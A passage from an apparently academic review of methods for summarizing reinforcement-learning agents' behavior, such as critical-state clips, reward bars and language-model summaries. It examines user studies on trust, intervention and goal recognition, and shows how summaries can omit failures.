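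*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) came closer to separating earned trust from overtrust by checking whether people who relied on an agent had a good one. The 280 participants corrected an agent that collected colored balls in a small grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent switched to a new policy, which could be better or worse than the old one. Three groups watched the two policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the grid it had just given feedback on, another on a random grid, and the third on a grid chosen to make the policies' scores differ as much as possible. A fourth group only read that the agent had changed, and had to accept the new policy.

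When the new policy was worse, people who watched the familiar grid made the right choice only 42.0 percent of the time. They accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. People who saw the grid chosen for contrast were right 72.7 percent of the time.

At the end, participants chose whether to play one more round themselves or let the agent play it, with their bonus depending on the score. In the contrast group, those who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no significant difference, so their choices had little to do with how good their agents were. The contrast group's result is stronger evidence of appropriate trust than a high rate of delegation would be. It still doesn't show that each person chose correctly, because someone who plays badly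 should hand over even to a mediocre agent. The choice also covered a whole game, so the result doesn't show whether participants would know when to intervene during one.

### Finding the lane where the car fails

Menkes and colleagues tested whether people can learn from a summary where to intervene. They built a deliberately flawed highway car that drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane switched to a policy that either only accelerated or only slowed down. Each of the 160 participants watched a five-episode summary, then looked at ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. Five of the pairs had a right answer, because the car was about to act badly in one of the two scenes.

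An algorithm produced the summaries by searching for the set of episodes from which another program could best learn to predict the car's actions. People who saw a summary that scored high on this measure picked the right scene more often than people who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02), and were more likely to identify the leftmost lane as the place to take over. This answers the question left open by the pooled driving analysis, because a general dislike of the car wouldn't have helped anyone choose between two scenes of the same car. But each question required a takeover in one of the scenes, so the study couldn't detect people who take over too often or too rarely. It also didn't compare these summaries with critical states or random clips.

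Menkes and colleagues agree that a car's behavior on an open road doesn't matter for takeovers, but the score they tested counts correct predictions in all the sampled states, including those on an open road. A summary could therefore get a high score partly by explaining behavior that no passenger needs to know about.

Participants in a pilot study also paid too much attention to crashes. When a summary contained a collision, they were more likely to match it with other videos containing collisions, regardless of the car's speed or lane changes. This resembles the Pong result, where a visible mistake affected people much more than a missing state did.

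### When people step in

These studies asked people what they would do in a paused scene. Records of people supervising a moving robot suggest that they don't decide state by state. For Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, eight people supervised a simulated robot during training on three manipulation tasks and could correct it at any time. The researchers estimated how good the robot's action was, compared with the best available one, at each moment. This was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. A better guide was the robot's recent progress,

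$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$$

which is how much closer to success the robot had come over the last $k$ steps, according to a reference policy. People took over when this had leveled off or turned negative.

The case argument doesn't account for this, because it is based only on the present state. A passenger might take over from a car that has waited behind a parked truck for a minute, even though waiting one more second is never a serious mistake. But a robot arm that gets stuck mostly wastes time, so the habits of eight people with such a robot may not carry over to emergencies, where a driver can't wait to see whether progress has stalled.

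Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were often worse than the reference policy's actions. A person who follows the advice to take over whenever the agent misses a critical state may not do better than the agent.

Expertise also affects when people take over. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recordings of a robot exploring four tunnels and let them intervene once per tunnel. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with moderate or substantial experience, who waited until closer to when the robot got stuck. Novices reacted to visible signs, such as the robot stalling or coming close to a wall, whereas the others gave it more time to recover. Only five participants had substantial experience, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions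 as independent.

Huang and colleagues assume that the viewer knows the task, but in the tunnel study, the experience that mattered included familiarity with how robots behave. An excellent driver who is new to supervising a self-driving car may grab the wheel long before she needs to. A summary could give her some of that familiarity in advance. The tunnel study didn't test this, because none of its participants saw a summary.

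The robot can also ask for help, so that the person doesn't have to work out when it needs help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used 134 simulated missions to train a tunnel robot to send an alert when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely to make a difference. They compared it with a robot that followed a simple rule, sending an alert whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, the trained robot made more progress per alert and gave its operators less work.

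This way, the operator doesn't have to remember a summary and infer what it left out. But the training measured progress by how much new ground the robot explored, which suits a robot that is stuck in a tunnel. A car that fails to recognize a pedestrian may keep making progress until it hits her, so this measure would not prompt it to ask for help beforehand.

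## Whether viewers recognise what the agent is trying to achieve

Researchers have trained several agents on the same task with different rewards and asked people what each agent was trying to achieve. Critical states might not help people much in answering, because agents with different objectives may all act alike in an emergency.

### Three Pac-Man agents with different rewards

In the study by Huber and colleagues, 133 participants watched summaries of Pac-Man agents trained on the normal score, on power pellets alone, or with an extra penalty for getting caught. Besides choosing which agent should play for them, they described each agent's strategy in their own words, then picked up to three objects that they thought mattered most to the agent. The six options were Pac-Man himself, ordinary pellets, power pellets, ghosts, blue ghosts (the ones he can eat) and cherries.

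The study had four groups of 33 or 34 people. Two groups saw diverse critical-state clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and two saw randomly drawn clips. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps on the screen. Huber and colleagues call the randomly drawn summaries "random" in their 2020 preprint and "likelihood-based" in the journal version. They use the latter name because a random draw mostly produces the situations an agent meets most often.

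Two of the researchers wrote the answer key in advance. An object earned 1 point if it was connected to the agent's goal or was the agent's main source of information. It lost half a point if the agent was rewarded for it but didn't focus on it, and a full point if it had nothing to do with the agent's reward.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Mean score for objects | Choices of the better agent that were correct |
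|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Huber and colleagues give effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations. A rank-biserial correlation is the chance that a random person from one group outscores a random person from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. For the objects, the advantage of critical states was 0.34 without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and 0.58 with them (p = 0.00003). If ties count as half, 0.34 means that someone who saw critical states would outscore someone who saw random clips about 67 percent of the time. For choosing the better agent, the advantage was 0.30 without saliency maps (p = 0.014) and 0.13 with them (p = 0.18).

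The choice of states clearly affected how well people picked out the important objects. Adding maps to critical-state clips made almost no difference. The effect of 0.58 is so large partly because people who saw random clips scored lower with maps than without. The researchers used only a one-sided test of whether the maps helped, which gave p = 0.965. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07, which is weak evidence that the maps lowered scores.

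### Pac-Man as a correct answer

The object score is a flawed measure of whether people recognized the agents' objectives. All three agents paid most attention to the area around Pac-Man, so "Pac-Man" counted as a correct object for each of them. The scores appear to be totals over the three agents. If so, someone who ticked only Pac-Man every time would have scored 3, more than the average in any group, without knowing what any of the agents was trying to achieve.

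Huber and colleagues also counted how often people named the specific object each agent was after. People who saw critical states named it more often, with or without saliency maps. This count comes closest to measuring whether viewers recognized the objective, but the researchers didn't test the difference for significance.

Critical states could help viewers recognise an agent's objective. If an agent earns points only for power pellets, its action values depend only on how many it will get and how soon. Its value gap should be large where the next move decides whether it gets one, so clips from such states will tend to feature power pellets. An agent with a different objective might make the same move there, but the state might not be critical for it, and its summary would then show something else. Random clips are less helpful because they mostly show Pac-Man travelling along corridors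 and eating ordinary pellets, which he does whatever his objective is.

Clips of ghosts closing in on the agent are probably less informative. All three agents lose future rewards if they are caught, so an agent with an extra penalty for being caught may flee much like an agent without one.

The written descriptions were a harder test because people had no list to choose from. An independent coder identified 67 ideas in the answers, which the researchers combined into 16 groups, such as "avoid ghosts", and scored with another key. The average score was 1.50 for critical states alone and 2.13 for critical states with saliency maps, but the difference was not statistically significant (effect size about 0.20, p = 0.088). Most of the improvement came from people who noticed that the agent was attending to Pac-Man's surroundings, which shows they had learned what information the agent used rather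 than its goal.

Saliency maps are also easy to misread. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over many parts of the screen, when it had not yet learned what to look at. In the main study, people mentioned the highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy.

### Showing the value of each kind of reward

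A more direct way to show what an agent wants is to split its action values by type of reward. This is called reward decomposition. The agent learns a separate action value $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$, and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose moving left is worth 12 points to a Pac-Man agent. The display might split this into 9 points from power pellets, 4 from ordinary pellets and 1 from ghosts, minus 2 for the risk of dying. If these numbers are drawn as bars, a viewer can see that the agent is mainly after power pellets, without having to infer it from the move alone.

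Septon and colleagues tested this display in two experiments, one with Pac-Man agents and one with highway cars. They recruited 164 people for each and analyzed the answers of 159 for Pac-Man and 127 for the highway. Each person saw a summary made of either critical or random states, with or without reward bars.

The three Pac-Man agents favored ordinary pellets, power pellets and blue ghosts. The four cars earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the rightmost lane. For example, "Fast and Furious" earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the rightmost lane. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent cared about more, or that it cared about both equally. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

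| Change to the summary | Accuracy on the highway | Accuracy in Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states instead of random ones, no bars | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Critical states instead of random ones, with bars | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Bars added to random states | Higher (p = 0.014) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Bars added to critical states | Higher (p = 0.018) | Higher (p < 0.001) |

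Septon and colleagues don't report effect sizes, but the p-values allow a rough estimate if the four groups were about equal in size. The advantage of critical states in Pac-Man without bars would then correspond to a rank-biserial correlation of around 0.35, close to the 0.34 that Huber and colleagues found for objects. The effect of the bars would be around 0.3 on the highway and 0.4 or more in Pac-Man.

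The selection of states therefore helped people recognize the Pac-Man agents' preferences when they had no bars, but it made little difference when bars showed them how much each type of reward contributed.

The comparison between bars and no bars is confounded by a change in format. People without bars watched videos, while people with bars saw only a still image of the state in the middle of each clip. The bars helped even though people couldn't see what happened before and after that state, but a still image may also have been easier to study.

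### How the bars gave the answers away

The Pac-Man experiment may exaggerate how useful the bars are. Before weighting, the agents' rewards were 1 for an ordinary pellet, 5 for a power pellet, −10 for dying, and 20, 40, 80 and 160 for ghosts eaten in succession. The agent that favored ordinary pellets had no special weights, so it earned at least 20 times as much for a ghost as for an ordinary pellet. It still concentrated on ordinary pellets because the maze is full of them.

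Septon and colleagues therefore couldn't use the reward function as the answer key. Instead, they decided what each agent preferred by observing its action values and its actions over several full games. The bars display those same action values, so people who saw them were seeing part of the evidence used to make the key. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the display may have been "too suited" to the task.

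This agent also shows that the question of what an agent is trying to achieve can have two reasonable answers. Its reward function gives far more for a ghost than for an ordinary pellet, while the agent mostly goes after pellets. A viewer who says it prefers ghosts is right about the reward for each item, but her answer would count as wrong under the answer key.

Reward bars also require an agent that has learned separate action values for each type of reward, and those types have to be meaningful to the viewer. Clips of critical states have neither requirement.

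### When two preferences are close

Septon and colleagues suggest that combining critical states with bars may help most when an agent only slightly prefers one reward to another. Their examples are the fast car's preference for speeding up over changing lanes and the ghost-eating agent's preference for blue ghosts over ordinary pellets, which had similar action values.

| What people saw | Correct about the fast car | Correct about the ghost-eating agent |
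|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| Critical-state clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Critical states with bars | 55% | 31% |

The combination did best in both cases, but the evidence that it works better is weak. The researchers picked these examples from seven agents, and for the fast car the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two groups with bars overlap heavily (34 to 54 percent and 41 to 69 percent). In Pac-Man, no group did better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. Critical states made people less likely to be wrong about the ghost-eating agent, but most people were still wrong.

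Septon and colleagues think that critical states didn't help on the highway because the cars had few different ways to behave. Another possible explanation is how they measured the value gap. On the highway, they subtracted the value of the worst action from the value of the best, and any car that crashed lost 3 points and all its future rewards. The largest gaps were therefore probably in states where one action led to a crash. All four cars had good reason to avoid crashing, so viewers would learn little about whether a car preferred speed or the right lane by watching it avoid a crash. The highway experiment was also smaller, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

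A follow-up by Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) replaced the ordinary clips with clips that compare what the agent did with what would have happened if it had taken another action. People who saw these clips together with reward bars, which show which rewards the agent expects from an action, identified the agents' preferences significantly better than people who saw either alone.

### Written summaries against videos

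Viewers of saliency maps and reward bars have to form their own general description of the agent, whereas in SySLLM a language model writes it. Admoni and colleagues ran each agent for 50 episodes, used a program to turn every observation and action into words, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to describe patterns in the agent's behavior from this text. They generated ten summaries for each agent and kept one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

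Their user study compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of the three agents in the key-and-door grid. The goal-directed and short-sighted agents both aimed to unlock the door in as few steps as possible and differed only in how far they could see. The random agent had no objective. Participants could therefore tell the agents apart by how they moved, without working out what any of them was trying to achieve.

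The study measured preferences and accuracy in separate tasks:

- For preferences, each participant watched two minutes of one agent's full episodes, then rated both a text and a video summary of it. The text scored higher on all eight rating scales, and 75.5 percent of participants considered it better for understanding the agent.
- For accuracy, each participant matched either texts or videos to recordings of the agents. The study thus measured accuracy for both formats, and they did not differ significantly.

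One of the eight rating scales, "accuracy", records only how accurate people thought the summary was. The abstract of the 2026 version by Admoni and colleagues presents the 75.5 percent preference as the main finding of the user study. That figure is a good reason to expect people to read such summaries willingly, but it isn't evidence that they understand the agent better afterwards.

One participant praised the text because "it describes information that isn't visible in the video". That information could be a real pattern the model found in 50 episodes, or the model could have made it up. The prompt also described the agent's task, so a summary that says the agent is trying to unlock a door may only repeat what the model was told.

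To check the model's texts for errors, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. Counting partial matches as half, the model's texts covered 81 percent of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82 percent of the model's points. One text said that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path, but all three students who assessed that agent rejected the claim. A reader with only the text could not have checked it. A video can also mislead by leaving things out, but it shows only what the agent did.

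### Four possible goals in Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked the question about objectives most directly. ("XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained one agent for each of four goals in the Atari game Ms. Pacman:

- Eat ordinary pellets, for 1 point each.
- Eat power pellets and blue ghosts, for 1 point each.
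- Survive, for 0.5 points per timestep.
- Lose a life as quickly as possible, by losing 0.5 points for every timestep alive.

The last goal is deliberately one that no human player would have. Developers may encounter such goals when they debug an agent, since a badly designed reward can lead the agent to pursue something nobody would think of.

One hundred participants each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of the agent's decision. Participants picked which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing and rated their confidence. A random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. In the table, "confident" combines the top two of the five confidence ratings, and the last two columns are calculated from the counts that Towers and colleagues report.

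| Explanation | Accuracy | Answers given as confident | Accuracy of the confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 timesteps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

None of these is a critical-state summary. The video comes closest, but a program chose it for its similarity to the moment in the question, without regard to the value gap. The study therefore doesn't show whether critical states help people recognize a goal, but it is useful as a guide to testing that.

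### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

Accuracy differed widely between goals, which the overall figures don't show. With the chart of expected rewards, people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 percent of the time, but averaged only about 30 percent on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign without understanding anything else about the agent's plans.

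People can also score well on an agent simply because they often choose its goal as their answer. When they saw only a sentence about the next action, they were right about the agent that was trying to survive 46.5 percent of the time. But they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions with this kind of explanation, so they would have been right about that agent 36 percent of the time if their answers had been unrelated to what they saw. They chose "lose a life" only 86 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat pellets.

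Even people who watched the videos confused goals that lead to similar behavior. When the agent's goal was to eat ordinary pellets, 41 answers were correct and 46 were "power pellets and ghosts". An agent that eats everything in its way as it crosses the maze gives evidence for both goals.

People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. They gave more than half of the 1,600 answers one of the top two confidence ratings, but only 38 percent of those answers were correct. With the videos, people were right more often when they felt confident than when they felt unsure, but only 20.8 percent of the 48 "very confident" answers were correct with the sentence about the next action, which is no better than guessing.

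Ratings of the explanations were just as misleading. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding at 3.56 for the videos and 3.50 for the sentence about the next action, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The chart of expected rewards got the lowest rating, 3.01, although people who saw it had the second-highest accuracy. A developer who relied on these ratings to choose an explanation could easily pick one that leads to fewer correct answers.

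The study has weaknesses that may have lowered the accuracy figures. Some participants said the instructions or the explanations confused them, and there were no attention checks after the opening questions. The agents also made moves that didn't suit their goals, which would mislead even a careful viewer. Four questions per explanation is too few to say much about any one person.

### Putting critical states to the same test

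A similar test of critical states would show one group of people clips with large value gaps and another group random clips of the same agents, as Huber and colleagues did, and ask both groups to pick each agent's goal from the four options. The results for each goal would matter more than the average. When a ghost gets close, an agent whose goal is to lose a life should run toward it, while the other three should usually flee. Critical-state clips should therefore make the first agent easy to identify, but viewers who see an agent flee would still have to choose among the other three goals.

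To tell the surviving agent from the one that eats ordinary pellets, a viewer may need to see what each does when no ghost is near. The pellet-eating agent has a reason to go after the last few pellets in a far corner, which the surviving agent may lack. If the surviving agent can move safely in any direction, its value gap is small at those moments, so a summary of its critical states would leave them out.

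## Failures that large value gaps do not pick out

A summary of an agent's critical states may leave out some of the agent's worst mistakes. The program that builds the summary ranks states using the agent's own action values, and a single error in those values can both make the agent take the wrong action and make the choice appear not to matter.

### Mistakes that shrink the gap

Suppose a car comes to a red light while other traffic is crossing. The true values are 0 for stopping and −100 for going. The table shows three cars that have learned different values for these two actions.

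| Car | Learned value of stopping | Learned value of going | Value gap | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate values | 0 | −100 | 100 | Stops |
| B: unrecognized danger | 0 | 1 | 1 | Goes |
| C: confident error | −60 | 1 | 61 | Goes |

Car B may never have encountered crossing traffic in training. Car C has the same fault, and it has also learned to expect a collision from behind whenever it stops. Both cars drive into the traffic, but a summary is much more likely to include C's mistake. The red light is a wrong-action critical state for C and a missed critical state for B.

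With only two actions, the relationship is simple. Let $g$ be the true gap and $e$ the amount by which the agent overrates the wrong action relative to the right one. The agent makes the mistake only if $e$ is larger than $g$, and the gap in its own values is then

$$\hat{g}=e-g$$

The gap is 101 − 100 = 1 for car B and 161 − 100 = 61 for car C. An error just large enough to cause a mistake therefore leaves almost no gap. For an error of a given size, the gap also shrinks as the true stakes rise. If car C made the same 161-point error in a choice with only 5 points at stake, the gap would be 156, and the harmless mistake would rank above the fatal one.

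A third action can put car B's mistake in the summary by chance. If B can also steer into a barrier, and has learned a value of −100 for doing so, the gap between its best and worst actions rises from 1 to 101. Viewers would then see the car run the light, although the large gap comes from the barrier. The gap between the best and second-best actions would still be 1.

Amir and Amir warn that because HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own values, a low-quality agent may fail to recognize states that people consider important. A weak agent's summary can still show failures. For example, the diverse summary of their weakest Pac-Man player showed a ghost catching the player. But viewers can't tell which other failures are missing from the summary because of the agent's values.

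More recent methods have a similar weakness. *StateMask* and *RICE* train a second network that replaces the agent's actions with random ones wherever this leaves the total reward roughly unchanged, and they treat those states as non-critical. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) objects that such methods depend on an already well-developed policy. At the red light, for example, Car B always goes and gets −100, while a car that chose at random would stop half the time and get −50 on average. Randomizing Car B's actions there would not lower its reward, so the state would not be marked as critical.

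*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* defines "true criticality" as the loss from acting at random. This measure has the same difficulty, even though it comes from simulated outcomes. For car B it is −100 − (−50) = −50, so a list ranked from highest to lowest would put this state near the bottom.

### Good agents can misjudge importance too

The same study found that an agent can perform almost perfectly and still misjudge which moments matter. One agent averaged between 20 and 21 points in Pong, out of a possible 21. As a quick measure of a moment's importance, the researchers took the difference between the log probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions. They compared this with the reward the agent lost when they made it act at random. The relationship was noisy, and over one range of scores the agent's network seemed to underestimate how much reward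 was at stake.

According to the study, earlier tests of such measures tended to miss moments that matter but score low. A common test replaces the agent's actions at the highest-scoring moments and checks whether its reward falls. This reveals high-scoring moments that don't matter, but leaves low-scoring moments untested. The researchers therefore sampled some moments at random and others evenly across the range of scores.

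More recently, *CARL* examined 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks in which an agent built on a language model searched the web. In each state, the researchers sampled the agent's next action several times and measured how much the final reward varied. The reward hardly varied in more than half the states, but its standard deviation was above 0.4 in about 10 percent.

High-criticality states had significantly higher entropy than low-criticality ones (p = 0.002). The effect size implies that a randomly chosen high-criticality state had higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality one about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A summary of this agent's lowest-entropy states would therefore tend to leave out the decisions that mattered most.

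*CARL* measures criticality only over actions the agent is likely to take. If the agent always enters the same bad search query, the reward doesn't vary and the state counts as non-critical, however much a better query would have helped. Measuring criticality this way also makes some association between entropy and criticality inevitable, because an agent with no variety in its actions can't produce varied outcomes.

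### Losses that build up slowly

Better action values would fix the problem at the red light, but they wouldn't help pick out losses that build up from many small mistakes. Suppose a car hesitates at 40 junctions and loses 0.5 points each time. It loses 20 points in total, twice as much as it could lose through a single decision with a gap of 10. Yet each hesitation ranks far below that decision, even if every value is exact.

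This is because a value gap measures the effect of changing one action while the policy makes all the later choices. Correcting one hesitation saves only 0.5 points, because the car still hesitates at the other 39 junctions. A viewer who saw one of these hesitations would probably consider it unimportant.

In experiments with the Atari game Beamrider, a single random action made little difference unless the measure of importance was above about 5. When the agent took 16 random actions in a row, it lost noticeably more, even from moments where the measure was as low as 1. The experiments used random actions, not the agent's own bad habits, but they show that a run of errors can be harmful even when no single error is.

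Admoni and colleagues describe what may be a slow loss in an agent that avoids moving obstacles. The agent succeeded in all 500 test episodes, but according to the language model's summary, it sometimes took longer routes or made unnecessary turns when obstacles were close together. However, the experts who checked these summaries agreed with only 77 percent of the points about this agent, the lowest share among the six agents they assessed.

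*Know your Trajectory* (2025) ranks whole trajectories instead of single states, so slow losses can affect the ranking. For highly optimized agents, though, it proposes showing only the few most critical states within one optimal trajectory, which would again make slow losses hard to see.

### Situations that never come up

A program can choose clips only from the situations it has recorded. The original HIGHLIGHTS summaries came from 50 simulated games. If a dangerous situation arises in one game in 100, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the 50 will include it. Admoni and colleagues made their HIGHLIGHTS videos from 300 episodes, which cuts that chance to 5 percent, but a situation that arises once in 1,000 episodes still has a 74 percent chance of being missed. If a driving simulator contains no pedestrians, more runs won't show how the car responds to them.

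This differs from the unrecognized danger at the red light. A summary recorded in summer would look the same whether the car had learned to handle icy bridges perfectly or had not learned to handle them at all.

This limitation also applies to methods that learn which states matter from recordings. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that their accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the recordings, which limits the methods' usefulness for unseen states.

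### Failures behind similar clips

A summary can omit a recorded failure with a large value gap if enough other clips have larger ones. Suppose a Pac-Man agent escapes from ghosts 40 times, with gaps between 15 and 20, and once turns into a dead end, with a gap of 12. A five-clip summary ranked by value gap alone would show five escapes.

Grouping similar states, as Huang and colleagues did, lets a summary cover more kinds of situation, but it can hide a failure when a similar state with a larger value gap is shown instead. Suppose a car stops at red lights by day, with a gap of 100, but makes car C's mistake at night, with a gap of 61. If both states are in one cluster and the program shows only the cluster's most critical state, viewers see the car stop by day but don't see its mistake at night.

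The formula for the gap makes this outcome likely. If both states have the same true gap and the agent values the daytime one accurately, the failure outranks the success only when $e-g > g$, which means the error must be more than twice the true gap.

One advantage of similar clips is that they can expose an agent that fails only some of the time, as redundant questions can in an alignment test.

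### Three Frogger players with different weaknesses

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested what viewers learn about agents' weaknesses from different kinds of clips. They used Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs to lilypads by crossing a busy road and then jumping from log to log over a river. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, and the cars and logs then speed up. The player has three lives and loses one if a frog is hit by a car, falls into the river or drifts off the screen, or if the player uses up the level's 100 moves.

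The researchers trained three agents and then ran each one for 2,000 test games:

| Agent | Design | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Sees cars at a moderate distance | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Sees cars from far away, which makes it overcautious | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
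| Fear-water | Sees like the optimized agent but loses 10,000 points for dying in the river | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

A summary that ranks states by the value of the best action minus the value of the worst would probably reveal the fear-water agent's weakness. On the grass between the road and the river, the agent values jumping into the water far below any other move. The gap there should be very large, so the clips would show the frog waiting beside the river until a car hits it or its moves run out. The agent's values are accurate for the reward it received, but it is making a confident error under the rules of the game.

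Running out of moves caused 70 percent of the high-vision agent's lost lives. This failure builds slowly, since each move takes away only 1 point. The agent's states record what lies in each of four directions but not how many moves are left. Its action values are therefore the same with five moves left as with 95, and its value gaps can't grow as the limit approaches.

### Eleven ways of choosing the clips

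These are inferences from the agents' design, because none of Sequeira and Gervasio's 11 kinds of summary used the value gap. They chose clips by "interestingness elements", such as how often the agent visited a state or how consistently it acted there. They calculated these elements from all 4,000 training and test games but took the clips only from the test games. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each.

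They recruited 82 people on Mechanical Turk and analyzed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, chosen at random, with videos of all three agents side by side. On average, 42 people saw each kind. The participants believed they were watching human players. For each player, they said where it spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

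The last two columns of the table show how far viewers' ratings of the three agents, relative to each other, differed from the agents' actual results. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the greatest possible difference.

| Summary | What the clips show | Relation to the value gap | Error about levels | Error about help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | States worth at least as much as every state that can follow | Compares states, not actions, so the gap can be any size | 0.28 | 0.03 |
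| Minima | States worth no more than any state that can follow | Same as for maxima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | States where the agent nearly always took the same action | The closest, similar to low entropy | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | States where its actions varied most | Similar to high entropy, so the gap may often be small | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | States it visited most | None | 0.00 | 0.73 |
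| Infrequent | States it visited least | None | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | Two of each | Same as for maxima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | Two of each | Both ends of the entropy scale | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | Two of each | None | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All | One clip of each of the first six kinds | Mixed | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | One longer clip, from a minimum to a maximum | Same as for maxima | 0.12 | 0.02 |

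A maximum can also have a large value gap. In the fear-water agent's highest-valued state, the river is straight ahead, and one wrong move would lose the agent 10,000 points. But a maximum from which every action leads to the same high reward would have no gap. Sequeira and Gervasio describe HIGHLIGHTS clips as representative of an agent's best performance, although the clips can also include its blunders.

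### Why good moments mislead, and bad ones too

Clips of only good moments gave viewers a poor idea of the high-vision agent. When viewers judged where it spent its time, their error was 0.70 with clips of either maxima or certain states, but only 0.04 with clips of uncertain states, which mostly occurred on the road. The agent's maxima and certain states were much like those of the optimized agent, whose maxima showed a frog on a log facing the lilypads. Such clips showed both agents about to score, but not how long the high-vision agent had taken to cross the road.

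Clips of only bad moments, such as minima or infrequent states, could lead viewers to think that all three agents failed to the same extent. Viewers tended to underrate the optimized agent when they saw its minima or uncertain states. However, a minimum is not necessarily a mistake. The optimized agent's minima included the starting positions, where play returns after a frog dies or reaches a lilypad.

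People who saw clips of maxima judged almost perfectly which agents needed help. Those who saw clips of frequent states judged levels almost perfectly but badly misjudged which agents needed help. People did reasonably well on both questions when the summary paired opposite kinds of clip. They did worse and were least confident when it included all six kinds, perhaps because the variety confused them.

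A summary of large value gaps could have the first problem even if nobody intends it. Mistakes shrink the gap in the agent's own values, so a competent agent's most critical states will tend to be ones where it acts correctly.

The study's scores need some caution because Sequeira and Gervasio did not report significance tests for them and part of the answer key is questionable. The key was based on where each agent died and ignored lives lost by running out of moves, so it left out most of the high-vision agent's failures. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so a viewer who said it needed practice there would have been marked wrong. Yet Sequeira and Gervasio write that this agent found jumping onto logs hardest.

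The Frogger clips also show two other kinds of omission. Because the fear-water agent would not jump onto the logs, clips from its test games couldn't show how it would have played there. And the high-vision agent had only two distinct maxima, so at least two of its four clips of maxima had to repeat a kind of state already shown. The program chose clips that were far apart in game score, so it could treat two nearly identical jumps as different.

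### What it takes to notice an omission

A defender of critical states could reply that an attentive viewer will notice what is missing. If a summary of a car's behavior shows no red lights, the viewer can conclude that the car doesn't treat them as critical.

How much she can conclude from the absence of red lights depends on how likely the summary was to include one if the car treats them as important. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the car treats red lights as unimportant, in which case the summary won't include one. If the summary of a car that treats them as important would include one 95 percent of the time, their absence raises her estimate to 69 percent. If it would include one only 30 percent of the time, because many other situations could fill the same few clips, her estimate rises only to 14 percent.

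She can't tell which figure applies without knowing how the program recorded and grouped the states, which the clips don't show. She most needs the summary to show her the dangers that don't occur to her.

The evidence suggests that people rarely reason this way. Missing critical states did not reliably lower trust, even in Pong. Sequeira and Gervasio warn that people may extrapolate beyond the clips, and that viewers' ideas of how a normal player behaves may influence what they assume about the rest of the agent's behavior.

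Checking a summary for missing situations would not reveal a slow loss. A summary of the high-vision agent could include the road, the river and the lilypads, so a viewer would find nothing missing, but she still wouldn't know that the agent usually loses its lives by running out of moves.

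## Other ways of choosing what to show

Viewers rarely notice what a summary leaves out, so several researchers have changed the rule for choosing clips. Some look for states where two agents act differently or states the agent doesn't normally reach. Others let viewers ask for the situations they want to see. A useful test of all these rules is whether they reveal that a car has learned to stop for pedestrians at crossings but not for those who step into the road elsewhere.

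### The pedestrian away from the crossing

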